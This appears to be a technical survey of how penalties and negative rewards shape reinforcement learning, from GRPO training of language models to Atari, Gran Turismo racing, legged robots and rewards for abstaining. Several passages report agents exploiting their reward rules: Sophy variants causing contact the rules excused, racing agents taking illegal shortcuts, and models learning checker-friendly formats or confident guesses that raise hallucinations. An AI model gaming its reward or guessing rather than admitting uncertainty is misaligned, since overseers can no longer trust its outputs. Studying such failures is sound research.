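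They then varied the weights and got the best results on the urology questions when failures counted about five times as much as successes. The general questions showed no clear optimum at that ratio. The urology scores are also erratic. With the failure weight fixed at 1, success weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave overlaps of 0.327, 0.263, 0.322 and 0.337. GRPO with equal weights scored 0.312 in one comparison and 0.301 in another, so differences of 0.01 mean little. The evidence for giving failures more weight than successes is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

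EAPO sets the weight of successes to 0.2 times the current entropy divided by the initial entropy, so the weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1 if entropy halves. FADE also shifts towards failures as entropy drops. EAPO kept entropy and answer length more stable than fixed weights did, but its average score of 0.664 is practically the same as the 0.662 for negative-only training.

Even with GRPO's ordinary weights, failures may have more influence than successes on what a model learns. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) calculated separate updates from answers with positive and negative advantages, then compared the direction of each with the final update. The updates from negative advantages matched it substantially better. The paper concludes that correcting errors often drives this kind of training more than strengthening good solutions does. The comparison doesn't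 measure whether the influence of failures improves the model. Decugis and colleagues also found that failures can dominate the direction of learning, and in their experiments this was harmful.

### When most attempts fail

Multi-step tasks, such as navigating a simulated house or buying a product in an online shop, often produce many failures and few successes. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, argue that penalties are dangerous in this situation. Each penalty takes probability away from the penalized output, and without enough successes to reinforce, that probability spreads over the whole vocabulary. Entropy then rises until the model's output becomes erratic. They call this "entropy collapse", although most researchers use that term for a fall in entropy.

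They therefore increase the weight of successes. They set the advantage of an answer with the highest reward in its group to 3, triple any other positive advantage, and leave negative ones unchanged. With right-or-wrong rewards and a group of eight, this changes little when only one answer succeeds, because GRPO already gives that answer an advantage of 2.65. If four answers succeed, the advantage of each rises from 1 to 3.

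Shi and colleagues also try to produce more successes. After an attempt, the model uses feedback from the task, such as an error message, to identify the turn where it went wrong. It then starts again from that turn with a written hint. The model trains on the original beginning joined to the corrected ending, with the hint removed so that it learns to do without it. The update ignores the beginning that the two attempts share, because otherwise a mistake at the last step would also penalize all the sensible steps before it.

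The full method outperformed the alternatives by a relative 5% to 52% on household, shopping, science and mathematics tasks. These gains include the effects of retries and more precise credit assignment, so they don't show how much the extra weight on successes contributed.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight of successes to a tenth, which seems to contradict this advice. But their mathematics model answered 63% of the test problems correctly before training, so a penalty usually moved probability towards a sensible alternative. If nearly every alternative is wrong, penalties have to eliminate them one by one, and a rare success carries far more information than a failure. Nie and colleagues got large gains from penalising groups in which every answer was wrong, but their model could already solve some of the problems and training lasted only 200 steps.

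### Penalties for old answers

Penalties are fairly safe as long as the model is trained on answers it has just produced. Once a wrong answer has become rare, the model seldom samples it and so is seldom penalized for it. If training keeps reusing old answers, the penalties continue even after the wrong answer has become rare.

The *log-probability* of an answer, which is the quantity a policy gradient raises or lowers, can't rise above 0, its value when the answer is certain. It has no lower limit. Suppose the model has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, and training applies the same stored penalty or reward five times with a learning rate of 1. The table gives the change in the stored answer's score at each update:

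| Update | Penalty: change in score | Probability afterwards | Reward: change in score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 27% | +0.50 | 73% |
| 2 | −0.73 | 7.9% | +0.27 | 82% |
| 3 | −0.92 | 1.3% | +0.18 | 87% |
| 4 | −0.99 | 0.2% | +0.13 | 90% |
| 5 | −1.00 | 0.03% | +0.10 | 91% |

Rewarding an answer changes its score less as the answer becomes more likely, while penalizing an answer changes its score more as the answer becomes rarer. After the third update, the model would produce the wrong answer only about once in 75 attempts, yet each further update on the stored copy still lowers that answer's score by almost the maximum amount. These updates have almost nothing left to correct, but they continue to change how the model writes everything else because all of its answers depend on the same network weights.

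PPO and GRPO limit this by using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 20%, a penalty stops affecting a token that has fallen from 50% to 40%. Penalties are not limited for tokens whose probability has risen. If a token has risen from 1% to 10%, the ratio is 10, and a penalty counts ten times as much. A reward would have no effect, because the ratio is above 1.2. Such large ratios are mostly a problem for rare tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows that, after a small update, the variance of the ratio is roughly proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so it is about 80 times as large for a token at 10% as for one at 90%.

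In the same paper, clipping also distorted the update, turning it about 47 degrees from the direction that new answers would have given, although its size was similar. Reusing each batch for 16 updates instead of 2 lowered DAPO's average on six mathematics tests from 38.7 to 36.0. The average fell less, from 39.9 to 38.7, with a method that gives wider limits to groups of tokens whose ratios vary more. These figures cover old successes as well as old failures, so they measure the effect of reuse in general.

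Other remedies apply specifically to old failures. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2's training left out answers with negative advantages if the current model had moved too far from them. Another method, BAPO, continually adjusts the clipping limits to balance the influence of positive and negative advantages. Shi and colleagues removed the probability ratio and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because the ratio is unreliable for answers that the model wrote with the help of a hint. Nothing then directly stops a repeated penalty, so they rely on the larger weight of successes to keep training stable.

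Generating new answers doesn't entirely remove the danger. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only model got worse even though it regularly generated new answers, and entropy rose out of control in Zeng and colleagues' negative-only training. Both models received only penalties, so no reward could restore a useful habit that the penalties had weakened.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Training can penalize a model for a correct answer if the checker wrongly rejects it. Automatic checkers often compare the final answer with a stored solution, and they may reject "0.5" if the solution is written as "1/2". *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers one such checker rejected were correct.

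Suppose four of a model's eight answers are correct, but the checker accepts only three of them. GRPO then gives each accepted answer an advantage of +1.29 and each of the others −0.77. The fourth correct answer would have received +1 if the checker had accepted all four, but now the model becomes less likely to repeat it. If the checker rejects all eight, GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group, while a fixed penalty of −1 would lower the probability of the four correct answers along with the incorrect ones.

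When a checker rejects correct answers, negative-only training is affected most because it learns only from rejected answers. With the checker that *TinyV* examined, 38.5% of its penalties would fall on correct answers. Positive-only training would not penalise these answers directly, but they would still become less likely as accepted answers became more likely. In either case, the model learns to write answers in a form the checker recognises.

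As the model improves, a larger share of the penalties fall on correct answers. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and all incorrect ones. If 50 of 100 answers are correct, it rejects 50 incorrect answers and 5 correct ones, so 9% of the penalties are mistakes. If 90 are correct, it rejects 10 incorrect answers and 9 correct ones, so 47% of the penalties are mistakes. Checking rejected answers a second time is therefore most useful late in training, when there are also fewer of them to check.

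## Penalties in games, robots and text generation

A single reward can cover a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong, but a racing car has to be fast, stay on the track and keep clear of other cars. The designer of the car's reward therefore multiplies each of several rewards and penalties by a chosen number, its *weight*, and adds the results. If a penalty's weight is too small, the agent accepts the penalty whenever the rest of the reward makes up for it. If the weight is too large, the agent avoids every situation that could bring the penalty, and the easiest way to do that is often to do nothing.

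### Standing still in Pitfall

In the Atari game Pitfall, the player runs through a jungle looking for treasure. *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that the game has only 32 positive rewards, scattered over 255 rooms, and that many actions bring small negative ones. A treasure is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, while falling into a hole loses the player 100 and rolling logs also take points away. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start, so they scored about zero.

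Standing still is a reasonable choice for an untrained agent. Suppose the agent loses 100 points on an average outing and finds a treasure worth 2,000 once in 100 outings. An outing is worth 20 − 100 = −80 points on average, while standing still is worth 0. A perfect player could collect about 112,000 points, but the agent stops exploring long before it has any skill. Smaller penalties would not be enough to fix this, because even without penalties the agent would have to find its first treasure by chance.

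Go-Explore avoids this problem by separating the search for a route from the learning of a policy. In the first phase, the program keeps a list of the places it has reached. It returns to one of them, explores at random from there and adds any new places to the list. A fall on the way loses points, but the penalty doesn't make the program stop exploring, because no policy is learning from the rewards yet. In the second phase, a policy learns to reproduce the best routes in a version of the game with random disturbances. The resulting agents scored 59,494 on average. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), reached 102,571. Both results relied on some knowledge of the game, which the designers used to define what counted as a new place.

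### Rewards cut to −1, 0 and +1

*Reward clipping* gave many Atari agents a further reason to avoid Pitfall's hazards. DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), used the same settings for seven games whose scores differ greatly in scale. During training, the paper replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged. This clipping limits the size of the prediction errors, so one learning rate can work for all the games.

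Clipping keeps the sign of a reward and discards its size. Suppose a route in Pitfall leads through three holes to a treasure worth 2,000. The real score is 2,000 − 300 = 1,700, but the clipped rewards add up to 1 − 3 = −2. An agent trained on the clipped rewards would do better to stand still and get 0, even if it had already found the treasure in earlier games. Clipping can therefore change which policy is best, unlike multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

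The 2013 paper acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost is worth at least 100 points and eating a pellet 25. After clipping, both are worth 1, so two pellets count for more than a ghost. The paper's alternative, Pop-Art, trains on the unclipped rewards but rescales the values the network learns to predict, so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to game points, stay the same.

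Pop-Art also made update sizes more uniform across games than clipping did. For 95% of the games, typical update sizes differed by a factor of less than 100 with Pop-Art, almost 10,000 with clipping, and more than a million with neither method.

Later Atari agents mostly used another method, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls target compression. The method applies a squashing function to the values the network learns to predict. A function based on the square root, for example, turns 2,000 for a treasure into about 44 and −100 for a fall into about −9, so one treasure still outweighs three falls. Agent57 used target compression and beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari test set, including Pitfall.

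Clipping rewards often works well on Atari, where many games have rewards of similar size. In other settings, the size of a penalty may be what matters most. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that clipping can hide important trade-offs in healthcare or drone control. For example, an agent could receive the same −1 for a mild side effect and a fatal one.

### Reckless and timid drivers

Gran Turismo Sophy is a program from Sony AI that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe its reward as a weighted sum that they tuned by hand. Before weighting, the terms are:

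| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or 0 while off course |
| Leaving the track | −(time off course) × speed² |
| Touching a wall | −(contact time) × speed² |
| Sliding tyres | A penalty that grows with the amount and angle of the slide |
| Gaining on a nearby opponent | Metres gained, negative if the opponent gains |
| Any collision with a car | −1 |
| Running into the car in front | −(difference in velocity)² |
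| Unsporting collision | A further −1 |

The weights differed between the three tracks, and not every track used every term. With squared speed, the penalty for a moment off course is four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h, which discourages the car from cutting corners at high speed, where a shortcut gains the most ground. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest track, squared speed would have made the penalties enormous, so Wurman and colleagues used unsquared speed there and doubled the penalty at two difficult bends.

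The off-course penalty made the car faster and kept it on the course more often. In time trials on another track, Sophy lapped in 114.47 seconds on average and stayed within the limits on 98% of laps. Without the penalty, it averaged 115.07 seconds and stayed within the limits on 90% of laps.

With a reward for progress alone, the agent had little reason to overtake. If the car in front was fast enough, following it earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added the term for gaining on opponents. Falling back loses as much reward as catching up earns, so an agent can't collect reward by repeatedly doing both, the way Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist collected it by riding in circles.

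Collisions were the hardest part to balance. As Wurman and colleagues removed collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and race officials found it much too unsporting. At Sarthe, a larger penalty for every collision made it "very timid". A car that avoids contact by staying well away from the others can't overtake. The additional penalty for unsporting collisions punished dangerous driving more than the light contact that is normal in racing.

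*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) produced both kinds of driver on purpose. Its method learned the weights for overtaking and collisions from people's choices between recorded races. After training, the researchers picked the most aggressive or the most timid versions of each agent, including agents trained with the game's default reward:

| Weights | Picked as | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Final place |
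|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking about 2.8, collisions 0 to 0.1 | Aggressive | 4.0 | 24.1 | 16.6 |
| Default reward | Aggressive | 4.0 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| Default reward | Timid | 2.7 | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| Overtaking 0, collisions 2.2 to 4.9 | Timid | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18.2 |

The timid drivers rarely collided but finished lower. The most aggressive drivers collided more than twice as often as aggressive drivers with the default reward, but they didn't attempt more overtaking or finish higher. Up to a point, a collision penalty therefore doesn't lower a driver's finishing position. The last two rows differ in both the overtaking weight and the collision weight, so the penalty isn't the only reason the timid drivers finished lower.

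Designers still find such weights mostly by trial and error. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave part of this work to a language model. It received a short instruction to win while driving fairly, wrote ten candidate reward functions with their weights, and revised the best one over four rounds. A second model compared the trained drivers, and a person commented on the winner of each round.

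All ten runs produced a driver that stayed within Sophy's limits for collisions and time off course, and three beat Sophy's average finishing place. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten drivers stayed within the limits. Ma and colleagues found almost no relation between how closely a reward function resembled Sophy's and how well its driver performed, so quite different sets of penalties can produce good drivers.

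### Penalties that grow during training

A walking robot should use little energy and move smoothly, since violent movements wear out its motors. Its designer can penalise the square of the *torque* (the turning force at each joint) and the square of any change in torque from one time step to the next. Squaring penalises abrupt changes more than gradual ones. A change of 3 units in one time step gets a penalty of 9, while three changes of 1 unit get a total penalty of 3.

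A penalty on the plain size of the change would come to 3 in both cases. It would discourage swinging back and forth, but not sudden movement as such. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses a steering penalty of this form for a camera-guided driver, and a separate term that penalises inconsistent steering over a short period. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) uses both kinds of steering penalty, together with Sophy-style penalties for collisions.

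Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, to follow commands for speed and direction. Low penalties on torque and joint speed gave unnatural movements. High penalties gave a robot that stood still, because clumsy walking costs more than it earns. They therefore started with low penalties and raised them during training. A simple example shows why the order matters:

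| Behaviour | Reward for following commands | Full penalties | Total at 30% of the penalties | Total at full penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.5 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Clumsy walking | 2 | −5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Practised walking | 4 | −2 | 3.4 | 2 |

With full penalties from the start, clumsy walking scores lower than standing still, so the robot would have to keep walking despite the lower score to discover that practised walking scores higher than both. With penalties at 30%, even clumsy walking scores higher than standing still. Once the robot walks well, the designer can raise the penalties without making it stop.

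Hwangbo and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a factor $k$ that started at 0.3, and after each round of training they replaced $k$ with $k^{0.997}$. Since $k$ is below 1, this moves it closer to 1 each time, to 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. They chose the starting value by watching whether the robot stood still during the first hundred rounds. The reward for following commands kept its full weight throughout. They limited its range because an unlimited penalty for missing the commanded speed would have made falling attractive early on.

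Hwangbo and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on the real robot. The robot followed random commands with an average speed error of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller, and used less torque (8.23 against 11.7 newton metres). It also broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%. These results come from the whole method, including a learned model of the motors, so the rising penalties explain only part of them.

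Someone familiar with the task needed about two days to tune the penalties for walking. A second policy, for getting up after a fall, took about a week, because concerns such as violent impacts or damage to fragile parts are hard to express as numbers. On the real robot, this policy succeeded every time only after Hwangbo and colleagues relaxed the limits on joint speed.

### Answers that run too long

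Language models that reason at length can write thousands of tokens for one problem, and training software cuts off any answer that reaches a set limit. Such an answer usually has no final result, so designers penalise it by default. According to *DAPO*, this can disrupt training, because sound reasoning may be penalised only for being long. In its experiments, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36 when cut-off answers were left out of the update.

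They also introduced a penalty that sets in gradually. If $L$ is the length of the answer, $L_{\max}$ the limit and $L_s$ the length of a buffer zone before it, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le L_{\max}-L_s \\ -\dfrac{L-(L_{\max}-L_s)}{L_s} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_s < L \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & \text{if } L > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Adding it raised the score from 38 to 41, after a different change had brought it from 36 to 38. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same penalty with a limit of 8,192 tokens and a buffer of 4,096. A correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, which gives these totals:

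| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5,120 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 6,144 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 8,192 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Even the longest correct answer scores higher than a short incorrect one. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the same penalty would reduce the longest correct answer's score to 0, the same as a short incorrect answer's. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves the penalty when it switches to those rewards. It also measures an agent's resource use relative to the episode's budget, so the formula works for any budget and for resources other than tokens.

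GRPO can greatly amplify a small length penalty. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct, but four are slightly too long and lose 0.05. The rewards are 1 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as in a group with four correct and four incorrect answers. If all eight answers are wrong, the shorter ones still get an advantage of +1, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers. DAPO avoids both cases by discarding groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong.

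Kimi k1.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in January 2025, was trained with a length reward that favors short answers. Among the answers to one problem, the shortest gets +0.5, the longest −0.5 and the others a value in between according to their length, except that incorrect answers get 0 instead of a positive value. If the answers range from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens gets +0.5 and an incorrect one gets 0, while at 3,000 tokens both get −0.5. Moonshot's researchers found that the length penalty could slow learning at first, so they started training without it and added it later. Hwangbo and colleagues delayed their penalties for a similar reason.

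Length penalties can also destroy what the model has learned. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, updated since), a survey, reports that accuracy often collapses early in training as answers get shorter. One remedy, GRPO-λ, penalises length only on the problems in a batch that the model solves most reliably. The survey also covers LCPO, which puts a target length in the prompt. One version penalises answers that are too short as much as those that are too long, so the model gains nothing by stopping early.

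*DARTS* (2026) aims to shorten answers because a few very long ones delay each round of training. Increasing the length penalty lowered performance on various tasks by 2% to 7%. *DARTS* instead leaves the reward unchanged and samples up to twice as many answers as it needs. For a group of eight, it keeps the seven shortest and the single longest. If the longest answer is the only correct one, it still gets a large positive advantage.

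### A missing answer box

An automatic checker has to find the final answer before grading it, so designers often tell the model to put the answer in a box and penalise it for not doing so. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer in a box, −1 for an incorrect answer in a box and −2 for an answer without a box. It also adds a length penalty, so a response that reaches the length limit before the box gets −3 in total.

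Suppose two of eight answers are correct, four are incorrect and two have no box. GRPO gives these advantages with and without the extra penalty:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if a missing box costs −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in a box | 1 | +1.61 | +1.73 |
| Incorrect, in a box | −1 | −0.23 | −0.58 |
| No box | −2 | −1.15 | −0.58 |

With the format penalty, the model learns sooner to box its answers, but training discourages wrong answers less strongly. When all eight answers to a problem fail, four with a box and four without, each boxed wrong answer gets an advantage of +1, so the model learns to box a guess. Once every answer is boxed, the format penalty has no effect, so it matters mainly early in training.

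A model that has only learned the answer format can appear to have learned mathematics. This may have happened when Shao and colleagues rewarded a model only for filling in an answer box. To measure the effect of a format penalty, a designer would have to check separately how many answers have the right form and how many of those are correct.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

It is easier to choose a limit, such as two collisions with other cars per race, than to decide how many metres of progress to deduct for each collision. A designer can give the agent this limit and let the training program find the penalty. The problem is then to maximise the expected return $J$ while keeping the expected number of collisions $C$ at or below the limit $d$.

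The standard method uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight $\lambda$ (lambda) that is zero or positive and changes during training. It combines the two aims in one expression:

$$J - \lambda\,(C - d)$$

The agent changes its policy to increase this expression, which amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of $\lambda$ per collision. The training program changes $\lambda$ to decrease it. If $C$ is above $d$, a higher $\lambda$ lowers the expression, and if $C$ is below $d$, a lower $\lambda$ does. This gives the update

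$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ (eta) sets the speed of the change. The penalty rises as long as the agent exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. With a limit of two collisions, $\eta = 0.2$ and a starting penalty of 1, three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Penalty per collision | Collisions per race | Above or below the limit | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
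| 1 | 1.0 | 5 | +3 | 1.0 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3 | +1 | 1.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1 | −1 | 1.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.6 |

In the third round the driver is more careful than necessary, so the penalty drops and the driver has more freedom to overtake. If training settles, the driver either averages exactly two collisions per race or stays below that limit without any penalty, with $\lambda$ at 0. Hwangbo and colleagues' factor, by contrast, rises on a fixed schedule whatever the robot does.

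Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University compared the two approaches on a language model in *Safe RLHF* (2023). One network scored how helpful each answer was, another scored how harmful it was, and the multiplier adjusted the penalty for harm. They also trained models with fixed penalties. Very high and very low penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Moderate penalties improved both, but less than the changing penalty did.

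In many tasks, a fixed penalty equal to the final $\lambda$ would have the same best policy. The multiplier has the advantage of finding this value in a single training run, and it can use other values on the way. But the agent takes time to respond to a new penalty, so $\lambda$ can overshoot and oscillate. If no policy can meet the limit, $\lambda$ keeps growing until the original task's reward has little influence on the agent. The limit also applies to an average, so a driver with ten collisions in one race and none in the next four still meets a limit of two per race.

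### Whose fault was the collision?

A program can penalize only what it can detect, whether the penalty is fixed or adaptive. Gran Turismo reports when two cars touch, but not who was to blame. Human officials assign blame during a race, and they consider the context, including what happens to the cars afterwards.

Wurman and colleagues tried to write rules that would penalise Sophy only when it was at fault. Trying to assign blame more accurately gave the agent more room for contact that the rules excused. The resulting agents had learned to avoid the collisions that the rules penalised, but officials and test drivers judged them much too aggressive. For the final races, Wurman and colleagues used penalties that were less fair to the agent but harder to exploit. They penalised every collision, whoever had caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds.

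Ma and colleagues met the same difficulty when they evaluated their drivers. Contact time alone was not enough to measure fair driving, because some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, where there were no other cars to hit, so they also measured time off course. Sophy beat a team of four leading human players by 104 points to 52 in October 2021, but officials penalised it twice at Sarthe for excessive contact.

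## Zero for "I don't know"

A language model can avoid wrong answers by abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know", much as a racing driver can avoid collisions by staying well behind the other cars. A reward of 0 for abstaining can make it pointless or attractive, depending on the reward for a wrong answer.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −k. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

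$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-k) = p(1+k) - k$$

This is above 0, the reward for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing is never worse than abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected reward is 1/365, which is more than the 0 for abstaining.

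The zero itself has no special role here. For any three rewards, the threshold is

$$\frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 give the same threshold, so a designer can discourage guessing without negative rewards by giving partial credit for abstentions.

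### Benchmarks that favour guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) applies this argument to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. It argues that *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements, persist partly because most benchmarks give an abstention the same 0 as an error. Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

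A benchmark score is not a reward, because the model doesn't receive it during training. It has an indirect effect, since developers who want a high score will prefer training methods that produce guesses. An example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same work, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column adds their scores with a penalty of 1 for each error:

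| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 per error reverses the order. With a penalty of 1, however, a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both, so on a hard test even a moderate penalty can favour a useless model.

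Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, since an error loses $t/(1-t)$ points. This is the earlier formula solved for the penalty. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9. For 0.75, their preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used a similar rule and explained it to candidates.

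If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a model that guesses often does best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains does best when it is large. The ranking then depends on a penalty that neither model was told. When the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers. Examiners can check this by asking the same questions with different penalties and counting the errors. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little influence while many other benchmarks reward guessing. They acknowledge that a scheme with only three outcomes still treats all errors as equally serious.

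### A third reward in training

When designers use the same marking as a training reward, models abstain much less often. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and rewarded it only for matching the correct answer. They tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted, so it should have abstained. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training, but within 100 training steps this fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

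*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward schemes in GRPO training. Both gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, but the binary scheme gave −1 for an abstention and the ternary scheme gave 0. The binary scheme never reinforces abstentions, because an abstention gets a negative advantage if its group contains a correct answer and zero advantage if the group contains only errors and abstentions. Under the ternary scheme, an abstention gets a positive advantage in a group that otherwise contains only errors, and a negative one in a group that otherwise contains only correct answers.

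They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and tested it with and without *retrieval*, which supplies documents from a search along with the question:

| Setting | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With retrieval | +1 and −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| With retrieval | +1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
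| Without retrieval | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Without retrieval | +1 and −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Without retrieval | +1, 0 and −1 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With retrieval, the third reward halved errors but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with two rewards. Without retrieval, it lowered errors by 40.9 points and accuracy by 4.1 points, leaving the model slightly less accurate than before training. Accuracy fell more on questions unlike those in training. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the model with retrieval got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong when trained with three rewards, and 26.1% right and 73.7% wrong when trained with two.

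Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The thresholds come from the formula above, and the other figures are for CRAG with retrieval:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They recommend 0 because it gave the best "truthfulness score", which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of errors. That score counts a correct answer as +1, an abstention as 0 and an error as −1, just as the recommended reward does. If the score also gave half a point for an abstention, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on what an abstention is worth to the people who use the model.

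### How normalisation moves the threshold

A designer who wants answers only above 90% confidence might set the penalty to 9. But GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can remove the penalty's size. Take two errors and two abstentions:

| Penalty | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
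| 9 | −9, −9, 0, 0 | −4.5 | 4.5 | +1 | −1 |

Yang and colleagues proved that this holds for any mixture of errors and abstentions. For any penalty above zero, if there are $a$ abstentions and $w$ errors, each abstention gets $+\sqrt{w/a}$ and each error gets $-\sqrt{a/w}$.

The penalty does matter in groups that contain all three outcomes. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, two are wrong and two are abstentions, so the model is right in 67% of its attempts. An abstention gets an advantage of −0.30 with a penalty of 1 and +0.42 with a penalty of 9. Both signs are correct, because 67% is above the 50% threshold for the first penalty and below the 90% threshold for the second. However, the model learns from many groups, and normalisation changes how much each group counts.

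A small penalty can then produce too much abstaining. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is only 9%, so a model that is right in 20% of its attempts should answer. Suppose each group has four attempts and four abstentions. In 41% of groups, all four attempts fail and each abstention gets an advantage of +1, the same as it would with a large penalty. When at least one attempt succeeds, each abstention gets a negative advantage, but usually a much smaller one. Averaged over all groups, an abstention gets +0.21, so the model learns to abstain. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average would be −0.06 and the model would learn to answer.

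Yang and colleagues saw this happen when they trained with normalisation and a penalty of 0.1. Within 50 steps, their model abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They therefore leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. In the example with two errors and two abstentions, the advantages are then ±0.5 for a penalty of 1 and ±4.5 for a penalty of 9. This preserves the threshold in the reward, but they note that a trained model may still misjudge its chances of being correct.

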